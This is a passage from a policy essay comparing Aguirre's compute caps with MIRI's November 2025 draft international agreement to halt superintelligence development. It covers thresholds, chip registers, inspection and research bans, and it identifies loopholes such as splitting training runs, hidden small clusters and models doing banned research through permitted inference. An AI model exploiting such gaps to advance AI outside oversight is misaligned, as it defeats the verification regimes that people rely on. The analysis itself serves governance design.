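Under this scheme, a national authority could license a system with all three properties if it stayed below the caps and its developer made a good enough safety case. Elsewhere in the essay, however, Aguirre writes that the gate must stay closed to full AGI, which he defines as AI that matches top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. The last row is ambiguous as well, because it covers a model that "also" exceeds a cap. A climate model trained with $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would break the general cap in the main essay, but its developer could argue that the row applies only to models that have all three properties.

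Regulators could easily classify some systems. GPT-4 counts as general but not autonomous or expert, and the protein-modelling system AlphaFold counts as expert but not general. Other classifications would be contentious. Aguirre lists DeepMind's MuZero as strongly general, although DeepMind trained it separately for each game it played. He also counts a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it autonomous, and a few hundred lines of software can turn a chatbot into an agent.

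The top licensed tier might soon matter for openly downloadable language models such as GLM 5.3. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 independently built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That is good evidence of autonomy and expert skill in one field. Its developer could reply that hacking doesn't prove broad expertise, and Aguirre doesn't specify how many fields a model must master or what score it would need. If the model did qualify for the tier, it would need a shutdown switch that nobody could remove, which is practically impossible once people have their own copies.

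Aguirre knows that these lines are blurred, and relies on liability to discourage developers from approaching them. Creators and operators of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. Judges could also halt dangerous training. These measures should influence companies that fear lawsuits, but would do little to deter a military laboratory.

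### Better algorithms and other measures

Like MIRI's drafters, Aguirre limits computation because governments can measure it more reliably than capability. He also thinks the losses from stopping would be modest. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, so specialised science could continue. People can still build superintelligence later if it turns out to offer something irreplaceable, but they may not be able to undo a disaster.

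He acknowledges that improving algorithms could defeat the caps. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for frontier AI, then after five years a developer could match today's $10^{27}$ FLOP model with

$$\frac{10^{27}}{2.5^5} \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

and the plan would require it only to start filing reports.

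OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers this much better than "just compute" because efficiency drives so much of the acceleration. A perplexity limit would apply to a developer who reached the same perplexity with fewer operations.

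But perplexity measures only pre-training, and Mowshowitz notes that it is hard to compare across models because they differ in their data and in how they divide text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same in OpenAI's own figures because most of the progress between them came from post-training. Aguirre's count includes post-training. Perplexity would work better as a warning that the compute cap has become too loose.

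### Raising and lowering the caps

The international agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged this "safe and advisable". Aguirre's example of the evidence required is "provable safety guarantees", by which he means mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Researchers can produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties, but he calls extending them to advanced AI very ambitious. Even if governments agreed that a proof was valid, they could disagree about whether it covered the right dangers.

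*Keep the Future Human* does not make clear who would have the final say on changing or lifting the caps. In one passage, the agency has the power to change the limits. In another, it agrees on them "via discussion with the signatories". The table of tiers keeps systems above the caps prohibited until there is an "international agreed lift". For the later choice of whether to build controllable AGI at all, Aguirre wants deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion. He proposes no voting rule for any of these decisions.

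If the agency needed unanimous consent to change the caps, a single cautious state could block an increase, and a state with a strong AI industry could block a reduction.

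## MIRI's draft agreement: training limits and the chip register

MIRI's draft agreement gives the United States and China the final say over its limits, whereas Aguirre leaves it unclear who would have the final say over his caps. The draft, which Scher and colleagues published on 18 November 2025, proposes a coalition that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and inspect every sizeable group of AI chips in its member states. MIRI kept the same numbers in its May 2026 summary. Articles II to VII of the draft contain the definitions, the governing bodies, the training limits and the rules on chips.

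### Two versions of the text

The draft changed quickly during 2025. When Scher presented it in August, it had sixteen articles, provided for an international agency, and required inspection of any cluster larger than eight H100s. A later version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and raised the threshold to sixteen H100s. According to a note to Article II, this is twice the size the book describes as clearly safe, but it is likely to stay safe for some time.

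The November agreement has the same FLOP limits and the same line for clusters. The main changes concern who makes the decisions.

| | Book treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may add others |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority | By consensus |
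| Technical staff | Secretariat of a new International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Who verifies compliance | Mainly the agency | Mainly the United States and China |
| Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | The agency reviews a report, and thirty days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Exemptions from the limits | Two thirds of the council | The Technical Body, unless a council member objects |

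The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains that, under the older design, states might not trust an agency with so much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members control it. The agency's voting rules could also produce results that neither superpower would accept. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting can change the training limits, so six states could overrule both the United States and China.

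Under the November draft, amendments take effect for all parties once the Executive Council agrees on them, and no other party has a vote. A country such as Brazil could recommend a change and attend a review conference every three years, but if it disliked an amendment, its only real choices would be to accept it or withdraw. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the rules faster. That is true when its two members agree, but they are the two countries most likely to suspect each other.

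### Presumed to be building superintelligence

Both versions define ASI as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No laboratory could safely test a system for that ability, and a company accused of building such a system would deny intending to. Both versions therefore require the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV.

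Suppose a drug company trains a model of protein chemistry with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP without asking for an exemption. Few people would expect the model to threaten humanity, but the agreement would treat the project as an attempt to build ASI, and Article II gives the company no opportunity to prove otherwise. An accuser would only have to prove the size of the run, which makes the agreement much easier to apply than the 2023 treaty, under which governments could argue about what counts as human-level AI.

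The drawback is that a careless company falls into the same category as a secret weapons project. That would matter a great deal in a crisis, since the agreement allows force against ASI projects as a last resort. The wording also leaves some doubt about smaller training runs. If a university trained a model with $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and forgot to report it, a hostile government could claim that the university had violated "the limits described in Article IV". The better reading is that the presumption applies only above the prohibited levels, but the agreement would be clearer if it included a sentence saying so.

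### The Council and the Technical Body

The Executive Council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Either of the Council's two founding members can overrule the Technical Body.

The Technical Body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and reviews new models. It can propose changes to the FLOP limits and to the size of cluster that needs inspection. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can make such a change immediately, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

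If tests in March showed that models trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP can do serious AI research by themselves, the Director-General could cut the training limit to $10^{23}$ the same day. If the United States then supported the cut and China opposed it, the limit would return to $10^{24}$ in April, and companies could apply to train models like the ones tested. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on the thirty-first day.

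This is the wrong default for a halt. An emergency reduction could instead stay in force until both Council members agreed to reverse it. A state that feared abuse of the power would object, but it would lose only some training runs while the two governments argued. Under the book treaty, a majority of the council could have kept the lower limit.

### What Article IV permits

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
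| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval |
| Post-training from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ | Prohibited |
| Other training from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Any training above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

Before a monitored run begins, the government must report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP. The Technical Body's staff may examine the data under supervision, but inspectors may not take any of it away. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must consent in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The draft does not limit their reasons for refusing or set a deadline for their answer.

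MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so one of $10^{22}$ should cost around $10,000. A Brazilian university would need two foreign inspectors on its premises for a $10,000 experiment, and either inspector could stop it because of an unrelated trade dispute.

The book treaty is less strict with small developers, although the agency can extend its thirty-day review any number of times. The treaty's commentary describes runs of this size as needing a report "but not approval", which is hard to reconcile with an article that lets the agency deny them.

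### Why the limits are so low

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Companies can use small experiments to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but they can't tell from this whether the model could automate AI research. The estimates also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that $10^{24}$ FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also bets that secret research won't make $10^{22}$ FLOP enough.

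The team does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets the limit below them because it cannot tell how far above them the danger starts. There are precedents for a limit that existing hardware already exceeds, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

However, MIRI's draft would not require anyone to delete a model. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those files, so the draft permits their use and restricts how far anyone may modify them. This rule is more realistic than the ban on possession in Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

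According to the commentary, the limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP is "meant to apply" to these older models, but the article covers any post-training, including that of new models. A developer that had lawfully pre-trained a model with $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP therefore could not use another $2 \times 10^{23}$ to post-train it, even though the total would be well below $10^{24}$.

### Adding up several runs

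The limits apply to each training run, and Article IV has no rule for adding up the compute of successive runs on the same model. A company could post-train an old model twelve times, using $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP each time. It would not have to report any single run, but together the runs would exceed the limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP.

A regulator could argue that the twelve runs form one "computational process", the phrase the draft uses to define a training run. The company would answer that each run finished before the next started. The regulator should win if the company planned the series from the beginning, but a researcher who improved a model a little every month would be a harder case. This question doesn't arise under Aguirre's accounting, which adds up all the training that went into a model.

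His method would also count the computation an older model uses to write training data for a new one. MIRI's definition excludes it because running a model does not change its parameters. A developer could therefore have a frontier model from 2025 produce enormous quantities of worked solutions, then train a new model on them without exceeding the limit. The inspectors could refuse to approve the run, but this protection depends on their judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

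### Pausing, restarting and exemptions

The Technical Body can pause a monitored run, or a whole class of runs, if it finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Body considers it safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome" or require a second review after a certain time, but either Council member could veto the pause.

Once a government has halted a run above the limits, only the Technical Body can let it resume. This rule is clearer than anything in the earlier texts, but it fits poorly with the ban. If a company had reached $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when its government intervened, the run would remain unlawful even if the Technical Body approved a restart. Presumably, such a run could resume only under an exemption.

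Article IV doesn't state what should happen to the partly trained model, so it doesn't require the company to delete the model or hand it over. A run that stopped at $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would leave a usable system, and if the company could keep using it, the company would have gained from the violation. Negotiators should at least require the company to seal the files until the Technical Body has decided.

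Exemptions can cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the Director-General considers safe, and can permit runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. For example, a hospital network might get permission to train a large model on medical scans. The draft has no test to distinguish such a model from a general one that knows a lot of medicine, and the network would have a reason to make its model as general as the exemption allowed.

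### How long a hidden cluster would need

Sixteen H100s running in an 8-bit format at half their top speed, as in the opening section's example, need two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP but only about 73 days to reach the post-training limit of $10^{23}$.

| H100s | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{23}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
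| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

The sixteen-chip threshold therefore protects well against a prohibited new model, since few developers would wait two years for a system that was already behind the frontier when they began. It protects much less well against post-training. Someone could download an open-weight model as large as DeepSeek-R1 and exceed the post-training limit in under eleven weeks, using hardware that no inspector had a right to visit. MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters this small, and claims only that a two-year run might be detected.

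### Which chips count

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Their owner has networked them to work together.

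An ordinary internet connection is slower than 25 gigabits per second, so people with a chip or two at home would not form a cluster by accident. But chips joined by a slower connection still count as one cluster if they are used together to train a model. For example, a company with ten H100s in Lyon and ten in Lille, joined by a 10-gigabit-per-second line, has two small groups of chips until it trains one model on all twenty, which makes them a covered cluster. An inspector could look up the line's capacity, but would need the company's software or traffic records to discover the joint training.

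The condition about location also covers owners who have no such plan. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building with eight H100s each. If each server belonged to a different university department, the university would have to declare them even if no department had ever used another's machine. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit work as an H100, so one server with eight B200s counts as roughly eighteen H100s.

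The draft also has a small gap at exactly sixteen H100-equivalents, such as two standard eight-chip servers. A covered cluster must have more than sixteen, while the exemption for unmonitored chips covers groups with fewer than sixteen. The owner of exactly sixteen probably has no duty to declare them, since they don't form a covered cluster, but changing "less than" to "no more than" in the exemption would remove the doubt.

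A larger uncertainty is what counts as an AI chip. The draft describes chips "designed primarily for AI computations", includes graphics processors by name, and leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. A gaming café with a hundred such computers would have the equivalent of 10 to 33 H100s in one room, so it might have to register as an AI data centre. Scher said in his talk that the team did not have gaming processors in mind. The annex would have to exempt the café without exempting a developer who bought thousands of gaming cards to avoid the register.

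### Declaring and moving the chips

Each party has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register. The register lists the chips' locations, types, numbers, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each party must update its register at least every 90 days.

Large data centres could usually stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then secretly repair them.

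The 120-day deadline conflicts with the drafters' own plan for finding the chips. Appendix D of Scher and colleagues sets this timetable:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

If a government had registered every cluster above 100 H100s by day 120 but was still looking for the rest, it would be on schedule under the appendix but in breach of Article V. A rival could use the breach as a pretext for ignoring its own duties. The commentary considers staged deadlines but raises the concern that they would give states more time to hide chips. A better rule might keep the 120-day deadline for clusters a government knows about and require it to promptly report any it finds later.

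Size largely determines how easy a cluster is to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them draws as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the site's transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Below 10,000 chips, electricity use no longer helps to identify a cluster, and authorities have to rely on sales records, interviews, informants and undercover purchases.

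A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is probably the most worrying case. It could finish a prohibited run in 12 days, and the drafters are unsure whether outsiders could find it. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 100 such clusters. The Chinese government might not know where all of them are, so an incomplete register would not by itself prove bad faith.

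### Watching the factories

Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips, from the factory until their installation in a declared facility. If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, it must stop making AI chips. Parties may normally sell chips to one another, but they need the Executive Council's consent to sell one another chipmaking machines. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither, although they could still rent computing time in a monitored facility. The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

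This is one of the more practical parts of the draft, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Scher guessed that about three factories make all the main processors. Most of that production is in Taiwan, which China claims, so Taiwan could hardly join a Chinese-led coalition as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a working precedent for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

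The article still needs annexes to define a chip factory, list the relevant hardware and describe the monitoring. Those details could take longer to negotiate than the article itself. The owners of a Chinese factory that made both phone processors and AI chips would want to show inspectors as little as possible of their manufacturing methods, while American officials would want to count everything that left the building.

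### Checking what the chips do

Article VII allows continuous checks inside declared facilities. Inspectors may use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. They mainly need to distinguish inference, which the agreement permits, from large-scale training.

The most promising method is for inspectors to replace the fast links between groups of chips with slow ones. When a developer trains a model on many groups of chips, each group processes different data, and the groups must repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to exchange, so with slow links the chips can still serve users but become very inefficient for a large training run. Scher acknowledges that this may stop working if developers get better at training over slow connections.

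If the Technical Body decides it cannot verify a facility, the owner must switch off the AI hardware there. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead lets development continue unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk. MIRI's default is better suited to a halt, because an owner who obstructs the inspectors loses the use of expensive chips.

Military and intelligence sites are a weak point in verification. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors there. Neither superpower would be likely to join without this concession, but a government planning to cheat would naturally choose one of these sites. Chips that securely monitored themselves would help, but the draft cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, and people have to be on site until then.

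The checks also assume that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing work on superintelligence. Three months later, MIRI reported that AI was, anecdotally, already speeding up development inside AI companies. If that continues, models running in a data centre that does no training could still help design their successors. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than checking for training.

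### How better algorithms loosen the cap

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

to fall to a tenth. A model that now needs $10^{25}$ FLOP would then fit under MIRI's cap. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection.

| Yearly improvement | Time until $10^{25}$ FLOP of work needs only $10^{24}$ | Cluster size that would replace 16 H100s after two years |
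|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4 H100s |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.8 H100s |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.4 of an H100 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 0.2 of an H100 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. After three years at that rate, governments would have to monitor groups of chips less powerful than a single H100, including powerful home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research as well as computation.

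The true rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) reaches different figures depending on which models it uses to estimate how much extra computation helps. Its central estimate is fivefold a year with Meta's first LLaMA models (95 percent interval 2 to 10) and fourfold with LLaMA 2 (1 to 10). A rate of 1 would mean that methods are not improving and the cap never loosens, while a rate of 10 would make the cap ten times looser every year.

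A single yearly rate may also be misleading, because efficiency gains may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that language-model training became about 3,360 times more efficient over a decade, or 2.25 times a year. For runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain may have been only twentyfold over the decade. This is mildly reassuring about home computers, but MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than those runs, so it could loosen much faster.

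The same analysis attributes 72 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. If progress comes in jumps like that, the cap could seem adequate at one review conference and be far too high before the next, three years later. Scher and colleagues share this worry and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

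The Technical Body would look for such changes by testing models trained with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a new model performed as well as an earlier model that needed ten times as much computation, the Technical Body could propose a lower limit. The tests would miss a method that researchers kept secret and would detect a public one only after somebody had used it.

Research controls cannot undo progress made before the agreement takes effect. In November 2025 MIRI imagined it taking effect in one to two years, and said recent improvement seemed much faster than threefold a year. At the threefold rate, a model trained at the cap after that delay would match one trained with 3 to $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP using 2025 methods, and at a sixfold rate it would match one trained with 6 to $36 \times 10^{24}$. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so a cap chosen to stay below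 such models could allow considerably better ones from the day it took effect. Negotiators who wanted to keep MIRI's original safety margin would have to start with a lower cap.

### Six stages in Appendix C

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. Appendix C describes a hypothetical route to adoption, which they do not present as a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and begin tracking chips.
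2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, while governments prepare for its social and political effects.
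6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would make the later ones easier. Two governments that had been tracking chips for years would have a fair chance of meeting the 120-day deadline, and inspectors would already have tried their methods. The opening steps are plausible even between rivals because neither government would have to give up much at first.

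But the route doesn't limit training until the fourth stage. During the first three, companies could buy chips, improve their algorithms and train larger models, which would make the eventual limits harder to enforce. A temporary freeze on larger training runs during the third stage would reduce this problem, though it would require much of the trust that the early stages are supposed to create.

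Appendix C has no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next. This matters little at the beginning, when either government can decline to go further, but much more between the fifth stage and the sixth, because that step would end the halt. If American scientists considered the safety problems solved and Chinese scientists did not, neither side would have a standard in Appendix C to cite, and the Council's consensus rule would keep the limits in place.

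## MIRI's draft agreement: prohibited research

The training limits in MIRI's draft would become less effective every year if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same computation. Article VIII therefore restricts that research, and Article IX provides for checks on the people who do it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because AI improves both when developers use more computation and when they use it better.

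The drafters assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a lawful run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve as much after five years as a run 243 times larger would on the agreement's first day. The true rate may be higher. In December 2025 MIRI suggested that catch-up progress, the rate at which developers learn to match an existing model with less computation, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. The computation needed would then fall tenfold in less than seven months.

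The drafters also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models. People learn from far less data than these models do, which suggests to the drafters that much more efficient methods exist. If someone found a method that needed few chips, the chip register would offer little protection, so Article VIII covers every approach to AI.

### The four categories

The draft restricts "only" research that would "materially advance" toward ASI or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

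1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.
2. Methods of distributed training that would let someone build ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute limits.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components.
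4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three prohibitions mainly protect the inspectors' work. If developers could train a large model on many small, scattered clusters, inspectors would have to find all of them. A new way to manufacture chips could let producers bypass the few factories that inspectors watch. More efficient chips would use less electricity, making a data centre easier to hide.

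Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains allowed if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This exemption is new. The book version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, covers much more research.

| Type of research | Book treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier AI | Significant gains in capability or dramatic savings in computation |
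| Distributed training | All methods | Methods that would allow ASI outside monitored facilities or evade the limits |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| Making and designing AI chips | All advances | All advances, perhaps subject to the same test |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities |

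The Technical Body's Research Controls division classifies restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division. They must "prohibit and prevent" Banned research, and may not fund, teach, publish or host it. The rules are broad so that they cover companies that split their work between countries. If a firm in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments are responsible.

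Article VIII has no criteria for choosing between the two classes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open what they should prohibit.

### How much progress is "dramatic"?

None of the qualifying words has a number attached. Few people would describe a 10 percent saving in computation as dramatic, but eleven such savings multiply to

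$$0.9^{11} \approx 0.31,$$

which is slightly more than a year's progress at the threefold rate. Eleven research groups could therefore publish a normal year's progress, and each could truthfully claim that its own paper was too minor to restrict.

The drafters' commentary is much stricter and says the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The book treaty does this, but it also restricts a student whose method saves 1 percent of training resources. Negotiators could compromise by using the two existing classes. A method that saved more than, say, 5 percent on a standard test could count as Controlled, and one that saved more than half could count as Banned.

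The research rules also apply to experiments of any size. A student who trains a small model with $10^{19}$ FLOP needs no permission under the training limits, but could still break Article VIII if the experiment tests a much better training method.

### A medical paper with a general use

Suppose a hospital laboratory in Toronto publishes a way to train tumour-detection models on fewer scans, and another group then finds that the method also cuts the computation needed to train language models by 40 percent.

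The hospital would cite the exemption for medical diagnosis, but the exemption applies only if the research does not advance general capabilities, and the second group's result suggests that it does. Even without the exemption, the paper would not automatically be restricted. The hospital could still argue that it had developed a method for reading scans, not for training general-purpose AI, and that a 40 percent saving is not dramatic. It would probably win, though probably not if the saving were 90 percent, which equals about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

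The hospital could not have known this before publishing, because someone had to try the method on a language model to discover its general use, and that experiment might itself be restricted. Article IX requires governments to set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries. These would help if the hospital noticed the general use before posting the paper online, but not afterward.

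### A more efficient phone chip

If engineers in Seoul published a design that halved the energy a phone uses to run AI, the draft, read literally, would restrict it. Many phone processors contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit specialised for running AI. The draft's definition of AI chips includes NPUs, and its fourth category covers any more efficient AI chip.

The engineers could answer that the definition requires a chip designed "primarily" for AI, and a phone processor does many other jobs. They could add that longer battery life neither brings ASI closer nor hinders inspectors. A rival government might reply that the four categories are examples of research that does bring ASI closer or hinder inspectors, and that engineers could build a data-centre chip from many copies of the same circuit.

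The engineers have the better case. Scher and colleagues write that phone chips are easy to distinguish from AI chips. They also say the agreement might later need to restrict consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, which implies that it does not yet.

A better process for making phone chips would be harder to defend. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips, so the improvement could easily count as an advance in AI chipmaking. Strict enforcement might then stop progress in phones and laptops too. That would be hard to reconcile with the hope Scher and colleagues expressed when they announced the draft, that the restrictions would barely affect fields outside AI.

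### Who draws the line

Every party sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which interprets the categories and answers researchers' questions. Article VIII has no voting rule for the division, so it would not settle a disagreement among representatives over whether to ban the Toronto method, monitor it or leave it unrestricted. The United States or China could veto the Technical Body's decision, but the veto would not establish a different classification.

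A deadlock would leave the disputed research outside Article VIII, which sets duties only for research that the division has classified as Controlled or Banned. Article I separately forbids governments to permit activities that materially advance toward ASI, so they could not ignore an obvious breakthrough. In less obvious cases, they would again have to argue about what "materially" means. It would be safer to treat all restricted research as Controlled until the division decides.

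The procedure for changing the categories also has a gap. Article VIII refers to the process in Article III, but Article III's list of ordinary technical changes covers only Articles IV to VII, IX and X. The book treaty includes Article VIII in its list, and the November commentary says the Technical Body would revise research definitions this way, so the omission is probably a mistake. A government that read the list literally could insist on a formal amendment. Both the United States and China must support an amendment, whereas an ordinary technical change can stand unless one of them vetoes it.

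The Director-General's emergency power to change the compute limits for thirty days also covers the boundaries of restricted research. A lapse in a research ban would do more lasting damage than a lapse in a compute limit. If a ban on a new method expired for a single day, its inventor could lawfully publish it, and readers would still know the method after governments restored the ban.

### Checking what researchers do

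Each government must assign a national agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Penalties must be strong enough to deter people, but each country sets its own. Scher considers prison sentences plausible.

The Research Controls division would develop the international checks. Article IX suggests three:

- American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, while the researcher's own government watches for misconduct.
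- Officials could monitor where people who used to do restricted research now work.
- American and Chinese auditors could work permanently inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

The book treaty would also have allowed officials to monitor researchers' whereabouts. The draft agreement sensibly drops this provision, which would have treated thousands of people like suspects. The drafters also point to a friendlier precedent, an international centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. A similar programme could help AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement.

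How many people officials would have to watch depends on who could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues give several estimates.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
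| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The estimate of 5,000 starts from the published contributor lists for six models, which contain 2,708 names in total. The drafters nearly doubled that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that disclose too little.

Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If 20,000 people had worked on it before, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 people. That is at least as large as the group the drafters consider critical today, although people working in secret would lack the chips and colleagues of a large company.

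Secret researchers might not need many chips at first. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number of chips the draft leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. They would have more trouble confirming their results, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

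State projects may be the hardest to check. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Even a government with no such programme would then struggle to prove that it had none.

### The list of approved techniques

Inspectors can also detect secret research by monitoring training. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only techniques on a list that the Technical Body maintains. If inspectors found an unknown method in a company's training code, they would have reason to suspect that it came from restricted research. A secret team might still invent a better method, but could not openly use it in a large data centre.

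Scher suggests having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

The list would also delay lawful work. Even if the division allowed the Toronto method, the hospital could not use it in a run of $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP until the Technical Body approved it, and the draft sets no deadline for approval. The list also would not stop anyone from using a new method in a hidden cluster or a smaller run.

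### When AI does the research

The checks in Article IX concern people, but an AI model can also propose experiments and write the code for them. ControlAI's plan prohibits AI from taking a major role in improving AI. The MIRI draft has no separate rule against this, but a company that used its model to do Banned research would still violate Article VIII. The violation would be hard to detect because the model's work is inference, which the agreement permits.

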